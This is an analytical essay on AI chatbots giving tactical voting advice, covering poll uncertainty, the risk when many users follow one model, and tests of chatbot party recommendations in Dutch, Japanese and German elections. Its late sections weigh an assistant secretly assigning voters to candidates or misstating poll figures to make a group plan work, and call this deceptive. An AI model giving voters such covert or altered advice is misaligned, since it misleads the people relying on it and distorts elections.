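This carries over only partly to a race for city council. Professional forecasters don't study every local primary, but an assistant could combine past results, turnout, endorsements and whatever polls exist for thousands of them, which is a big advantage. But an assistant could match the best humans and still be inaccurate, because the humans would be guessing too. And the systems people enter in forecasting contests are set up to forecast, so they may be far more careful than a free chatbot that reads two news stories and answers in seconds.

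Most local offices have no polls at all, and even a big city's polls can have small samples. Emerson College Polling's *Bass leads primary for LA Mayor with 30% support* (2026) drew on only 350 likely voters in Los Angeles, which implies a margin of error of about five points. The result also depended heavily on who turned out. Among voters over 60, Karen Bass had 47 per cent, Spencer Pratt 25 and Nithya Raman 6, while voters under 40 put Raman first with 31 per cent and Pratt third with 13.

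A good adviser can allow for this uncertainty because it changes the advice in a predictable direction. In the three-way plurality race, a Cole supporter should switch to Birch if they rate Birch above about 4, assuming a typical polling error of five points. If the typical error is ten points, Cole has a much better chance of winning, and the threshold rises to about 7.5. A Cole supporter who rates Birch at 7 should therefore switch if the typical error is five points, but not if it is ten.

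With no information at all, the three possible ties are equally likely. If p is the chance of each, the earlier formula becomes:

gain from switching to Birch = p × (b − 10 − 2 × (10 − b)) = 3p × (b − 10)

This is negative whenever she likes Birch less than Cole, so she should vote sincerely. An assistant that can't find a reliable poll can therefore still give good advice by suggesting that voters choose their favourite. The danger is that an assistant will find one bad poll, or a leaflet's bar chart on a party website, and treat it as precise.

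### Stopping Spencer Pratt

The Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 shows that forecasting can be hard even when the rest of a tactical voting decision is simple. Mia Taylor was torn about the race but wanted to stop Pratt, and Claude told her to vote for Bass, the incumbent, rather than Raman. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not give the date of the chat or Claude's reasons.

The top two candidates would advance to a November runoff, so the best vote for stopping Pratt depended on whether Pratt was more likely to be nearly tied for second place with Raman or with Bass.

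For most of the campaign, Raman was clearly the right tactical choice for Taylor, because Bass seemed safe. Bass led Emerson's poll of 9–10 May with 30 per cent, and the Miami Herald (2026) reported a later poll in which Bass was still ahead while Pratt and Raman competed for second.

The last big poll made the question harder. *Poll shows Bass, Raman and Pratt in tight race for mayor* (2026) compares it with the same Berkeley institute's March poll. Haskell (2026), in *LA mayoral race tightens as incumbent Bass fights for re-election*, gives the last poll's margin of error as three points. The table compares both polls with the vote count.

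| Poll or count | Bass | Raman | Pratt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll, 9–15 March | 25 | 17 | 14 |
| Poll, 19–24 May | 26 | 25 | 22 |
| Early count | 35 | 22 | 30 |
| Final count | 34.3 | 29.0 | 25.5 |

If each candidate's share varied independently around the May figures with a standard deviation of four points, a tie for second between Raman and Pratt would have been about a third more likely than one between Bass and Pratt. A vote for Raman would still have been better for stopping Pratt than a vote for Bass, but not by much.

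There was also a reasonable case for Claude's answer. Between March and late May, the share of undecided voters fell from 26 to 10 per cent, while Raman and Pratt gained eight points each and Bass gained only one. If the remaining undecided voters had split the same way, Raman would have come first with about 30 per cent and Bass would have been level with Pratt on about 27, so Bass would have been the one who needed the vote.

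Analysts still thought Bass would probably reach the final, according to The Blaze, and Race to the WH's *Los Angeles Mayor Race Polling 2026* (2026) described Bass as fairly well placed to do so. Bass did reach the final, finishing 74,616 votes ahead of Pratt, while Raman finished only 29,804 ahead of Pratt. If about one in eight of Raman's voters had instead followed the advice Claude gave Taylor, Pratt would have taken Raman's place in the final.

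Even the partial results were misleading at first. With roughly 500,000 of about 853,000 votes counted, Pratt led Raman by more than 40,000 votes, and FOX LA's *LA mayoral primary* (2026) described Pratt as Bass's likely opponent. Later ballots favoured Raman, who overtook Pratt over the following weekend, according to CBS News' *Nithya Raman defeats Spencer Pratt to face Karen Bass*.

On the evidence available before the vote, Claude's advice was probably wrong for Taylor's stated goal, clearly in mid-May and narrowly by the end of the month. It did her no harm, since her one vote didn't decide anything and Pratt lost anyway. But Claude gave her only a recommendation, so she had no way to notice the problem. One more sentence would have let her notice it: "This assumes Bass is at risk of finishing behind Pratt; if you think Bass is safe, vote for Raman."

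A different goal could also have made Bass the right choice. "Stop Pratt" can mean keeping him out of the final or out of the mayor's office, and the two goals can require different votes. Suppose a voter rates Bass at 10, Raman at 6 and Pratt at 0, is sure that Bass will reach the final, and gives Bass a 45 per cent chance of beating Raman there. A final between Bass and Raman is worth 7.8 to her (0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 6). A final between Bass and Pratt is worth 10 times Bass's chance of winning it. If she puts that chance above 78 per cent, she should prefer a final between Bass and Pratt, and voting for Raman would make that final less likely.

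That voter would have had reason to worry, because Race to the WH warned before the primary that Bass was in serious danger of losing in November. Raman beat her in the final by 54.9 per cent to 45.1, so someone who mainly wanted to keep Bass as mayor but voted for Raman to stop Pratt would have helped the candidate who defeated Bass.

Pratt's supporters had no reason to vote for anyone else, because Pratt was never safe enough to spare a vote. Raman's supporters had no reason to either, because a vote for Raman was also the vote most likely to keep Pratt out. Only people who preferred Bass, or who were torn as Taylor was, needed tactical advice, and the assistant should first have asked them whether they minded Pratt reaching the final or only Pratt becoming mayor.

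## What happens when many voters follow the same model

A single tactical vote almost never changes who wins, but a popular assistant may give the same advice to thousands of voters in one election. In the earlier example of a million voters, the forecast had C and R tied for last place, and one R supporter who switched to C had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding which of them was eliminated. If 1,000 R supporters switched, their combined chance of deciding it would be about 1 in 50. If 20,000 switched, it would be about 1 in 3.

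Correlated advice is advice that moves many voters the same way because it comes from the same model or the same sources. It can help like-minded voters act together, but a tactic that would have worked for a few of them can elect the candidate they like least when many use it.

### How large the group has to be

In an electorate of n voters, a group usually needs on the order of √n members to change the result, or about 1,000 in an electorate of a million. Xia and Conitzer proved this in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008) for a class of voting rules that includes plurality and ranked-choice voting. If the group grows more slowly than √n as the electorate grows, its chance of being able to change the result tends to zero. If it grows faster, it can almost always elect whomever it likes, even when it is a tiny share of the voters.

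The square root appears because independent choices mostly cancel out. If a million people each toss a coin to choose between Ash and Birch, the gap between the two totals will typically be about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. If another 100 people all vote for Birch, they turn an Ash win into a Birch win about 4 per cent of the time. An extra 1,000 do so about 34 per cent of the time, and an extra 3,000 almost 50 per cent of the time, which is nearly every time that Ash would have won.

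A group's power to change the result grows gradually as voters join it, with no jump at the thousandth. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that in an election with n voters, the power of a group of c√n voters rises smoothly as c increases. For smaller groups, *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) cites a lower limit on the chance of successful manipulation under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. This limit grows in proportion to the group's size.

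The figure of 1,000 is also imprecise. Mossel and colleagues give a formula for a group size that is certainly large enough. With three equally popular candidates and a million voters, the formula gives about 464,000 people to guarantee a 95 per cent chance that a particular group could elect any candidate. Far fewer would normally be enough, as the coin-tossing example shows. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required number grows with the electorate.

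The result rests on four assumptions:

- The number of candidates stays fixed as the electorate grows.
- The voting rule treats all voters alike.
- Each voter's ranking is an independent draw from the same distribution, in which every possible ranking has some chance of coming up.
- Every candidate keeps a real chance of winning, however large the electorate.

Real voters violate the third assumption because they watch the same news and talk to their neighbours. The fourth fails whenever one candidate has a clear lead. If each voter has a 52 per cent chance of picking Ash and otherwise picks Birch, Ash's expected lead among a million voters is 40,000, and random variation of 1,000 or so hardly matters. Among ten million voters, the lead grows to 400,000 but the variation only to about 3,200. Mossel and colleagues note that when a candidate's chance of winning shrinks towards zero like this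 as the electorate grows, electing that candidate requires a group whose size is proportional to the electorate's.

Changing the result of a lopsided race therefore takes far more than √n followers. In the earlier poll, Ash had 45 per cent, Birch 42 and Cole 9. For Birch to overtake Ash in an electorate of a million, more than 30,000 of Cole's 90,000 supporters would have to switch.

The theorems also assume that somebody can tell the whole group how to vote. They measure the group's power over the result but not whether its members would like that result.

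### Tactics that fail when too many people join in

Elkind, Grandi and colleagues (2017) point out that when several voters could each gain by voting tactically, they are playing a game with one another. Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, study the simplest version, in which voters with identical preferences all consider the same insincere ballot and everyone else votes sincerely. They call the ballot safe if it helps these voters when some number of them cast it and never hurts them, however many do.

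Here is a ranked-choice election in which a tactic is unsafe.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | L | C | R |
| 16 | C | L | R |
| 14 | C | R | L |
| 27 | R | C | L |

If everyone votes sincerely, R drops out and C beats L by 57 to 43. L's supporters would rather L faced R in the last round, because L would win that contest by 59 to 41. An assistant therefore tells them to use the push-over tactic and rank R first, L second and C last. The next table shows what happens as more of them follow this advice.

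| Followers | Example | L | C | R | Drops out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 29 | R | C beats L, 57–43 |
| 4–8 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 33 | C | L beats R, 53–47 |
| 10–12 | 11 | 32 | 30 | 38 | C | R beats L, 52–48 |
| 14–22 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 45 | L | C beats R, 55–45 |
| 24–43 | 30 | 13 | 30 | 57 | – | R has a majority |

With two followers, R still finishes last and nothing changes. With six, C drops out and L wins, as the assistant intended. With 11, L still reaches the last round, but so many of L's supporters have ranked R first that L loses it. With 18, L drops out, and the remaining sincere L ballots move to C and save C. From 24 followers on, R has a majority of first choices. (Two candidates tie for last place with 3 or 13 followers, and the last round is a tie with 9 or 23.)

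The tactic works for only five of the possible numbers of followers, and for 23 of them it elects R, the worst candidate for L's supporters. If all 43 follow the advice, nobody ranks L first and R wins by 70 to 30.

A two-round election can go wrong in the same way. Slinko and White give an example with 23 voters, four of whom like A best, B second and C least. If everyone votes sincerely, A and B reach the second round and B wins. If two of the four vote for C in the first round, A faces C in the second round and wins easily. If all four vote for C, A misses the second round and C beats B by 12 to 11.

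Some tactics fail because too few voters use them. In one Borda count election, ten of the 41 voters have the same preferences and could rank their second choice first. If between two and six of them do so, their least favourite of the five candidates wins. If eight or more do, their second choice wins, which they prefer to the result of sincere voting.

Protest votes carry a similar risk. In *A Theory of Protest Voting* (Myatt 2012), supporters of a candidate vote against her to send her a message, but if too many do so, she loses to an opponent they dislike. Each protest vote makes another one less worthwhile. If an assistant told every disappointed supporter that a protest vote was harmless, enough of them could cast one to make her lose.

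Compromising, by contrast, elects C instead of L in the earlier ranked-choice example whether one, two, 20 or all 31 of R's supporters rank C first. Slinko and White call such a move an escape because voting sincerely already gives these voters their worst result, so misjudging how many others will follow can't leave them worse off.

With three candidates, every compromise is an escape, since its purpose is to stop the voter's least-liked candidate. It can still fail, as it would have in Pierce County if too many of Bunney's supporters had compromised and McCarthy had won anyway. Under plurality, compromising is safe with any number of candidates, except in some tie-breaking cases. Moving votes from Cole to Birch doesn't change the other candidates' totals, so Birch is the only possible new winner.

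Slinko and White also prove that under every voting rule with at least three possible winners and no dictator, a voter sometimes has a safe tactical vote. An assistant that recommended only safe tactical votes would therefore still have some to recommend.

This matters more for an assistant than for a voter acting alone, because an assistant can't count the people who follow its advice. *Complexity of Safe Strategic Voting*, by Hazon and Elkind, describes a voter who announces a tactic that an unknown number of like-minded people may copy. The description fits almost exactly if the announcer is a chatbot. Its developer may know how many people asked about an election, but not how many of them followed its advice.

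### Private impressions and public polls

Advice can also change how voters expect each other to vote. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) models a plurality election in which a majority dislikes one candidate but splits between two challengers. Myatt's example is the 1970 Senate race in New York, which James Buckley, a conservative, won with 2,288,190 votes against two liberals, Richard Ottinger (2,171,232) and Charles Goodell (1,434,472). Ottinger would have won if about 8 per cent of Goodell's voters had switched to him.

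In Myatt's main model, voters see no polls, and each has only a private impression of which challenger is more popular, based on her own feelings and conversations. These impressions can be fairly accurate. If 60 per cent of the anti-Buckley voters prefer Ottinger, a voter who learns the views of 42 of them chosen at random, including her own, will identify the stronger challenger about 95 per cent of the time.

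Myatt shows that a Goodell supporter whose friends mostly favour Ottinger has less reason to switch to Ottinger if other people are voting tactically too. Her vote matters only if one of the challengers is almost level with Buckley. When voters respond strongly to their impressions, a challenger needs only a slight lead in real popularity over the other to draw level with him. The situation in which Ottinger needs her vote then looks much like the one in which Goodell needs it. She can't be confident which she is in, so she tends to stay with Goodell.

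Myatt calls this negative feedback. As a result, only some voters switch, and a few of them switch to the weaker challenger because their friends gave them a false impression of the race. On balance the stronger challenger gains, but the weaker one keeps many votes, as Goodell did.

A poll that everyone sees has the opposite effect. A voter who sees Ottinger ahead knows that other voters have seen it too and expects them to move to Ottinger, which gives her more reason to do the same. Myatt proves that if the poll is precise enough compared with voters' private impressions, this bandwagon continues until they all support one challenger. Because the poll still has some error, that challenger may be the less popular one.

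Local polls have been rare in the elections where this matters most. Myatt notes that pollsters carried out 47 national polls before the British general election of 1997, but only 29 constituency polls, covering 26 of the 659 seats. In the other seats, voters had to rely on impressions, past results and leaflets. An assistant that forecasts any seat on request could give hundreds of constituencies something close to a public poll for the first time, which could set off bandwagons.

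How close chatbot advice comes to producing Myatt's bandwagon depends on whether users realise that others have had the same information. A chatbot answers in private, so users may take its forecast for personal advice. Those who do will still shift their votes in the same direction, but they won't expect others to, so the shift won't prompt further switching. That protection will weaken as people learn that their neighbours are getting the same answer.

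A bandwagon can be useful because a shared forecast gives a divided majority a way to agree on a candidate, which would have helped New York's liberal voters in 1970. The danger is that the forecast, and therefore whoever made it, also determines which challenger benefits.

### Everyone answers the same poll

Voters benefit from converging on one candidate under plurality voting, but in a top-two primary they can benefit from splitting their votes among candidates. Splitting is harder when they all take the same advice.

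Suppose 44 of 100 voters prefer Birch, 30 Ash and 26 Cole, and the top two candidates go to a final. If everyone votes for their favourite, Birch and Ash go through. Twenty of Birch's supporters want above all to keep Ash out of the final, and they all consult the same assistant. In the latest poll, Birch is safe and Cole is four points behind Ash, so the assistant tells each of them to vote for Cole. If between 5 and 13 of them switched, Birch and Cole would both finish ahead of Ash. But all 20 switch, so Cole gets 46 votes, Ash 30 and Birch 24, which puts Ash in the final and eliminates Birch.

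If another poll appears before election day, it shows Birch in danger, and the assistant sends all 20 back to Birch, which restores the original result. The advice can reverse with every poll, and Ash reaches the final each time. Voters who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out of the Los Angeles runoff had the same kind of choice between Karen Bass and Nithya Raman, though there is no sign that chatbot users swung that race.

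Theorists call such sequences iterative voting: voters see the current totals and may change their votes before the result becomes final. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues show in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* that the votes may never settle, using a very small plurality election. Ash has two fixed votes. One other voter prefers Birch, then Cole, and another prefers Cole, then Birch. Both start by voting for their favourites, so Ash leads with two votes to one each for Birch and Cole. Either voter could create a tie with Ash by switching to the other's candidate. But if both switch at the same time, Birch and Cole still have one vote each, and the two voters can keep switching forever.

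The problem arises when voters change their votes at the same time. Meir and colleagues prove that under plurality voting, with equal votes and a fixed tie-breaking rule, voters always stop switching eventually if they take turns and each backs the best candidate she can make win. People who ask friends or read newspapers over several weeks are more like voters taking turns, while thousands of people who consult one model after the last big poll are more like voters who switch simultaneously.

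Ranked-choice voting is less stable. Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues prove in *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules* that it can cycle even when voters take turns changing their votes. In their example with four voters and four candidates, every candidate leads in turn before the first one leads again.

Some elections also have a stable result that voters can't reach. *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting* (Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs, 2026) gives an example of a plurality election with five voters, in which one candidate would beat each rival head-to-head. Four of the voters rank someone else last, and the result is stable only when all four vote for this candidate. But the voters never reach this stable result if they all start by voting for their favorite and switch only to a candidate who then wins and whom they prefer to the previous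 winner.

All these elections are tiny examples designed to show what is possible. Real voters also change their minds for reasons other than polls, which slows any cycle. There is better evidence that copies of one AI model can fall into such a cycle by themselves. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini a daily choice between two roads, each of which slowed as more drivers used it. The copies knew only their own recent routes and travel times. Almost all changed roads every day, so the crowd moved from one road to the other. The average journey took 96 minutes, compared with 60 if they had split evenly.

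### What weakens the effect and what strengthens it

The number of people who take tactical advice from one model is probably still small. In the British survey described earlier, 4.5 per cent of respondents had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for. Suppose that share holds in a constituency with 50,000 voters, a fifth of these AI users ask about tactics, half of those who ask use the same model, and half of that model's users follow its advice. About 110 people would then be following the same model. That is about half the square root of 50,000, which is 224, so they could decide a very close race but not many others.

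Tactical votes by users on different sides can also cancel out. In the ranked-choice table, six of L's supporters ranked R first and L won. R's supporters like L least, so the same assistant might advise them to compromise by ranking C first. If two of them do, R drops out and C beats L by 57 to 43, so L's supporters gain nothing from their six insincere votes.

But the effects may not cancel out, because the two sides rarely have equally useful tactics. Conservatives had no tactical decision to make in the New York race, so an assistant that gave everyone correct advice would have helped only the liberals.

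Competition between models offers a further safeguard if their mistakes differ. Suppose 1,000 undecided voters are told to back either Birch or Cole, with a separate coin toss deciding the name for each voter. One candidate will typically end up about 32 votes ahead. If all 1,000 get the same name, the gap is 1,000. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between any two answers, the typical gap is about 318 votes, ten times the gap for independent answers.

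Different chatbots could make the same errors because models learn from similar text and find the same polls on the web. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites research showing that when different language models answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer. A single model can also make errors that are hard to explain. In a German test described in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found that one model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. Everyone who relies on that model gets the same slant, even if other chatbots don't share it.

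A forecast can also come true because voters act on it. Suppose Ash has 40 supporters, Cole 31 and Birch 29, and all of Cole's and Birch's supporters want Ash to lose. An inaccurate poll puts Birch ahead of Cole, so assistants advise Cole's supporters to switch to Birch. If two of them do, Birch really is ahead of Cole, and an accurate second poll can show the same order as the first. More of Cole's supporters then switch, and Birch wins. Anyone who compares the forecast with the result will conclude that the forecast was right, although Cole had more support than Birch before assistants gave their advice.

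In the top-two example, voters acting on the forecast made it wrong, which at least exposed the mistake. Tactical voters in that race move to the candidate in danger of missing the top two, and if enough of them do so, they put the other candidate in danger. In a plurality race, they move to the challenger who is forecast to be ahead, which widens that challenger's lead and can hide an error in the forecast. Developers who look back at results are therefore least likely to find errors in plurality races.

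### Should an assistant count its other users?

When forecasting an election, an assistant should clearly account for how its other users will respond to the forecast. They are part of the electorate, so ignoring their response makes the forecast less accurate. If 20 of Birch's supporters are about to move to Cole, Birch isn't safe, whatever the last poll showed.

Choosing what to recommend is harder, because the best advice for one voter may be bad advice for the group. In the ranked-choice table, 11 followers caused R to win. If one of them goes back to a sincere ballot, ten remain and R still wins. An assistant that looks at each ballot separately, treating the other ten as fixed, therefore finds nothing wrong with any of them. But all 11 would have been better off if it had told them to vote sincerely, because C would have won instead. The thought experiment in Anthropic's constitution,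 in which 1,000 people send the same message, applies directly here, so the assistant has to consider what happens if they all follow its advice.

The simplest way for an assistant to account for its other users is to recommend only safe tactics. It then doesn't need to estimate how many people will follow its advice, and it can be open with everyone about what it recommends. It can suggest compromising in a three-way plurality race but should not suggest push-overs. The rule can fail when the assistant advises more than one group, because Slinko and White's definition of safety assumes that everyone outside the group votes sincerely. Birch's supporters could safely move to Cole, and Cole's to Birch, but if an assistant advises both groups to move, they may swap candidates, like Meir and colleagues' two voters. The assistant can avoid this by giving both groups the same forecast.

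Safe tactics don't help the 20 Birch supporters in the top-two race, who need some of them to switch and the rest to stay. An assistant could pick who switches at random. If it gives each supporter a 45 per cent chance of being told to vote for Cole, about nine will switch, and Ash will miss the final about 96 per cent of the time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) argues more generally that agents who reason alike about the same information overload whatever they are choosing, and that they can avoid this by randomising independently.

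The plan depends on knowing how many people will follow the advice. If only ten of the 20 do, it works about half the time. In a real electorate, where thousands might ask, chance would matter much less, but a wrong guess about how many people follow the advice would do just as much damage.

Language models are also bad at choosing at random without help. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put four copies of a model in a group where ideally a third of members would take part. When all four prompts contained the same long identification number, 91 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 per cent if the copies had chosen independently. Even when the copies were told to choose randomly and independently, 61 per cent of the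 GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 per cent of the Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. Mixing models might not help much, since GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models usually made the same choice in a separate comparison when they were given the same number.

Including a separate random number in each prompt solved the problem. In all 768 answers, the copies took part if their number was below one-third and stayed out otherwise. A developer who wanted randomised advice should therefore use ordinary software to draw the random numbers.

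Assistants could also warn users that others may be getting the same advice, but the road experiment shows that such a warning can backfire. A daily tip naming the less crowded road kept the average journey to 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence saying that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96 per cent of the copies crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of those copies could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Claude Haiku and another Gemini model shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road.

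Warning only some of the copies worked better. In groups of 20 copies, the average travel time was 71 minutes when none got the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. Copies that didn't get the warning saw plain travel times. Groups of 20 people still split almost evenly when everyone got the warning. That is reassuring about an assistant whose users read the warning and decide for themselves. It is less reassuring when people ask the model to decide for them, because the model's own response to the warning then determines the choice.

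An assistant that takes account of other users in its advice gives up some candour, and how much depends on how it gives the advice. The worst way is to change the facts. To stop the 20 from all switching, an assistant could tell them that Birch and Cole are level on 35, a forecast that would come true if exactly nine of them moved. But the poll has them on 44 and 26, and a voter who asks how the candidates stand should get those figures.

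Secretly assigning voters to candidates is also deceptive, though less so. Two voters with the same preferences would ask the same question and get different candidates' names. Each would assume the assistant had named the best candidate for her, when it had chosen that candidate to make a group plan work. If they compared answers, they would have good reason to stop trusting the assistant.

The assistant could instead explain the problem and leave the draw to the voter:

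> Cole needs a few more votes to keep Ash out of the final, but if most of Birch's supporters switch, Birch could miss it instead. Other people may be getting the same answer. If you'd be happy to help either Cole or Birch, you could toss a coin.

If all 20 toss a fair coin, Ash misses the final about 94 per cent of the time, almost as often as under the secret plan. But in this honest version, a voter who knows that others are tossing coins may decide to leave the switching to them and vote for Birch, and if everyone reasons that way, Ash gets through. Some of the secret plan's success may have depended on people not knowing about it, and the assistant should give up that part.

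A developer might want to go further and coordinate all its users. Central coordination works better in some shared tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of AI agents, each acting for a different user, with a single agent acting for everyone. The single agent got better group results in all four settings, which included a clinic's calendar and a shared computing budget. In one setting, it met a particular user's request about twice as often.

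Patients who share a calendar can all get appointments, but an election for one office has a single winner, and the assistant's users disagree about who it should be. A coordinator that helped Birch's supporters block Ash would be working against the Ash supporters who use the same product. It could offer both sides the same service, but the side with more users or a more useful tactic would gain more from it. It would also need to know how its users planned to vote, which would give them a reason to mislead it. A company that sorted its customers by voting intention and told each group how to vote would be campaigning for several sides at once.

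## What mass voting advice has done so far

Nobody has yet shown that chatbot advice changed the result of an election. For that to happen, chatbots would have to recommend the same party to very different voters, which they have done in several tests. Enough voters would also have to follow the advice, and the evidence on that comes mostly from persuasion experiments and from the websites and apps that gave tactical advice before chatbots did.

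### Two Dutch parties out of fifteen

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to create imaginary voters whose answers each matched one party's positions. It gave these profiles to four chatbots and asked for the three best parties for each (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and reports that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

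There were 15 such parties, so a perfect adviser would have put each first about 7 per cent of the time. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put the far-right PVV first in 30 per cent of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25 per cent. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) puts the two parties' combined share at more than 56 per cent, and at more than 80 per cent for one chatbot. Four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

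The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because one party on each side drew in the profiles around it. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a language model picks the party that looks like a safe choice for the voter's side of the spectrum and is poor at distinguishing parties with similar views.

The parties' chances of winning do not seem to explain the chatbots' advice. GMA News' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* reports that the two favourites were polling at 20 and 16 per cent, so the chatbots recommended them more often than even their popularity would justify. Dutch voters also have little need to abandon a small party, because a party needs so few votes to win a seat. A CDA supporter whom a chatbot sent to the PVV would have given up their preferred party for no tactical gain.

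The election results show no obvious effect of the advice. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats. D66, a liberal party that the chatbots seldom put first, narrowly won the most votes, and the CDA gained 13 seats. This doesn't prove that the chatbots had no effect, because nobody knows how people would have voted without them.

A rough calculation suggests that chatbot advice might have gained the PVV about 10,000 votes. About 10.6 million people voted, and 10 per cent of Dutch adults had told pollsters they were likely to ask a chatbot for election advice. The calculation assumes that 10 per cent of voters did ask, that one in ten of them took the first suggestion, and that the chatbots named the PVV ten percentage points more often than its support justified. The gain would be about a seventh of the votes needed to win a seat, but D66 beat the PVV to first place by fewer than 30,000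 votes.

De León, Votta and colleagues point out that many people consult StemWijzer and Kieskompas only days before an election, and they expect the same of chatbots. If so, thousands of voters will act on the same answers at once, with too little time for anyone to find and correct a mistake.

The authority ran a second test for the municipal elections of March 2026, in which many parties stand in only one town. Erikson reports that chatbots recommended these local parties significantly less often than national ones. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post from an email company, says under 1 per cent of recommendations from five chatbots named a specific local party. That figure is hard to interpret without the prompts, because a chatbot can't name a local party unless it knows where the voter lives. Still, local parties win a large share of the vote in Dutch towns, so an adviser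 that overlooks them leaves out some of the strongest parties.

### Why Japanese left-wingers got the Communists

In the last week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026, Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall, the Stanford political scientist who thinks AI companies are too timid, ran a much larger test. According to Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, they created 36,300 voter profiles that varied by gender, region and views on 12 issues, such as defence spending, nuclear power and the consumption tax. They asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, which party each voter should support.

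The models' recommendations depended mainly on the voter's policy positions. Changing a voter's stance on an issue moved a party's share of recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved it by 0.5 to 7 points. But for left-leaning profiles, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds roughly 0.9 per cent of the seats. At least three other parties took similar positions on the issues tested, so good matching would have spread the recommendations across all of these parties.

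A general bias towards the left doesn't explain this. When Hall and Miyazaki left out the voter's policy views, three of the five models mostly recommended the governing Liberal Democrats, and four of the five rarely named the Communists.

The researchers trace the pattern to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, whereas Japan's main news organisations disallow AI companies' crawlers for copyright reasons. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. Hall writes in Free Systems that the researchers also asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations. The models labelled the big newspapers and broadcasters correctly every time but often mistook the Communist site for independent journalism.

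This explanation is plausible, but citations can't confirm it, because a model might choose the party first and then look for pages to support the choice. A better test would be to block the party's site and ask the same questions again. The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hall repeated the basic experiment with the latest ones from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and thinks all four would probably still give a left-leaning voter the same answer.

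The advice was also poor tactics for a voter who wanted to defeat the Liberal Democrats. The models steered left-leaning voters toward the same party, the Communists, but Japan fills most lower house seats by plurality in single-member districts, where Communist candidates rarely win.

Hall expects parties to start writing web pages for chatbots, as they once learned to write for search engines. Tactical voting advice seems especially vulnerable to this. A party could post a page for every district claiming that only its candidate can win there, and a model that treated the page as local news would repeat the claim as a forecast.

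### The same habit in Germany

In the German test described in the previous section, Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views on taxes, immigration and climate change of 6,022 people who had voted in the February 2025 federal election, along with how much each issue mattered to them. They then compared Gemini's recommendations with a formula that picked the closest party, using experts' estimates of where the parties stood.

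Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the voters. The formula chose it for 19 per cent, and about 15 per cent had voted for it. Die Linke, on the far left, got under 2 per cent of Gemini's recommendations and 5 per cent of the formula's. Gemini usually identified the voter's side of politics correctly but chose a different party on that side than the formula did, so the AfD mostly gained voters whom the formula would have matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP.

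The advice was still better than these figures suggest. Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70 per cent of voters. Following its advice would have moved just over half of voters to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and only about 12 per cent to one further away. People with little education or little interest in politics stood to gain the most. Three issues are a small part of what decides a vote. Even so, a model can evidently help most of its users while pushing thousands of votes in one direction.

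Under an electoral threshold, a push like that can leave a party with no seats. Gemini also hardly ever recommended the BSW, a new party that combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. The BSW received nearly 2.5 million votes but won no seats because it finished about 9,500 votes short of the 5 per cent threshold. Atkinson and Saproza ran their test long after that election, so the pattern they found in Gemini's recommendations did not affect the result. In a similarly close election, a popular assistant that hardly ever recommended a party could keep it out of parliament.

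The three countries' results don't fit a single ideology. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) found that older models leaned clearly to the left when asked to cast their own votes in ten two-candidate contests, yet Gemini over-recommended a far-right party to Germans. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties. In the Dutch, Japanese and German tests alike, the models steered voters from one part of the spectrum toward one party, often one that gets a lot of attention or publishes a lot of text. Developers who test only for a left or right slant could miss this, because a chatbot that sends half its users to each extreme looks balanced on average.

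### How far voters follow a chatbot

The best measurements of a chatbot's influence on votes come from experiments in which it tried to persuade people. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

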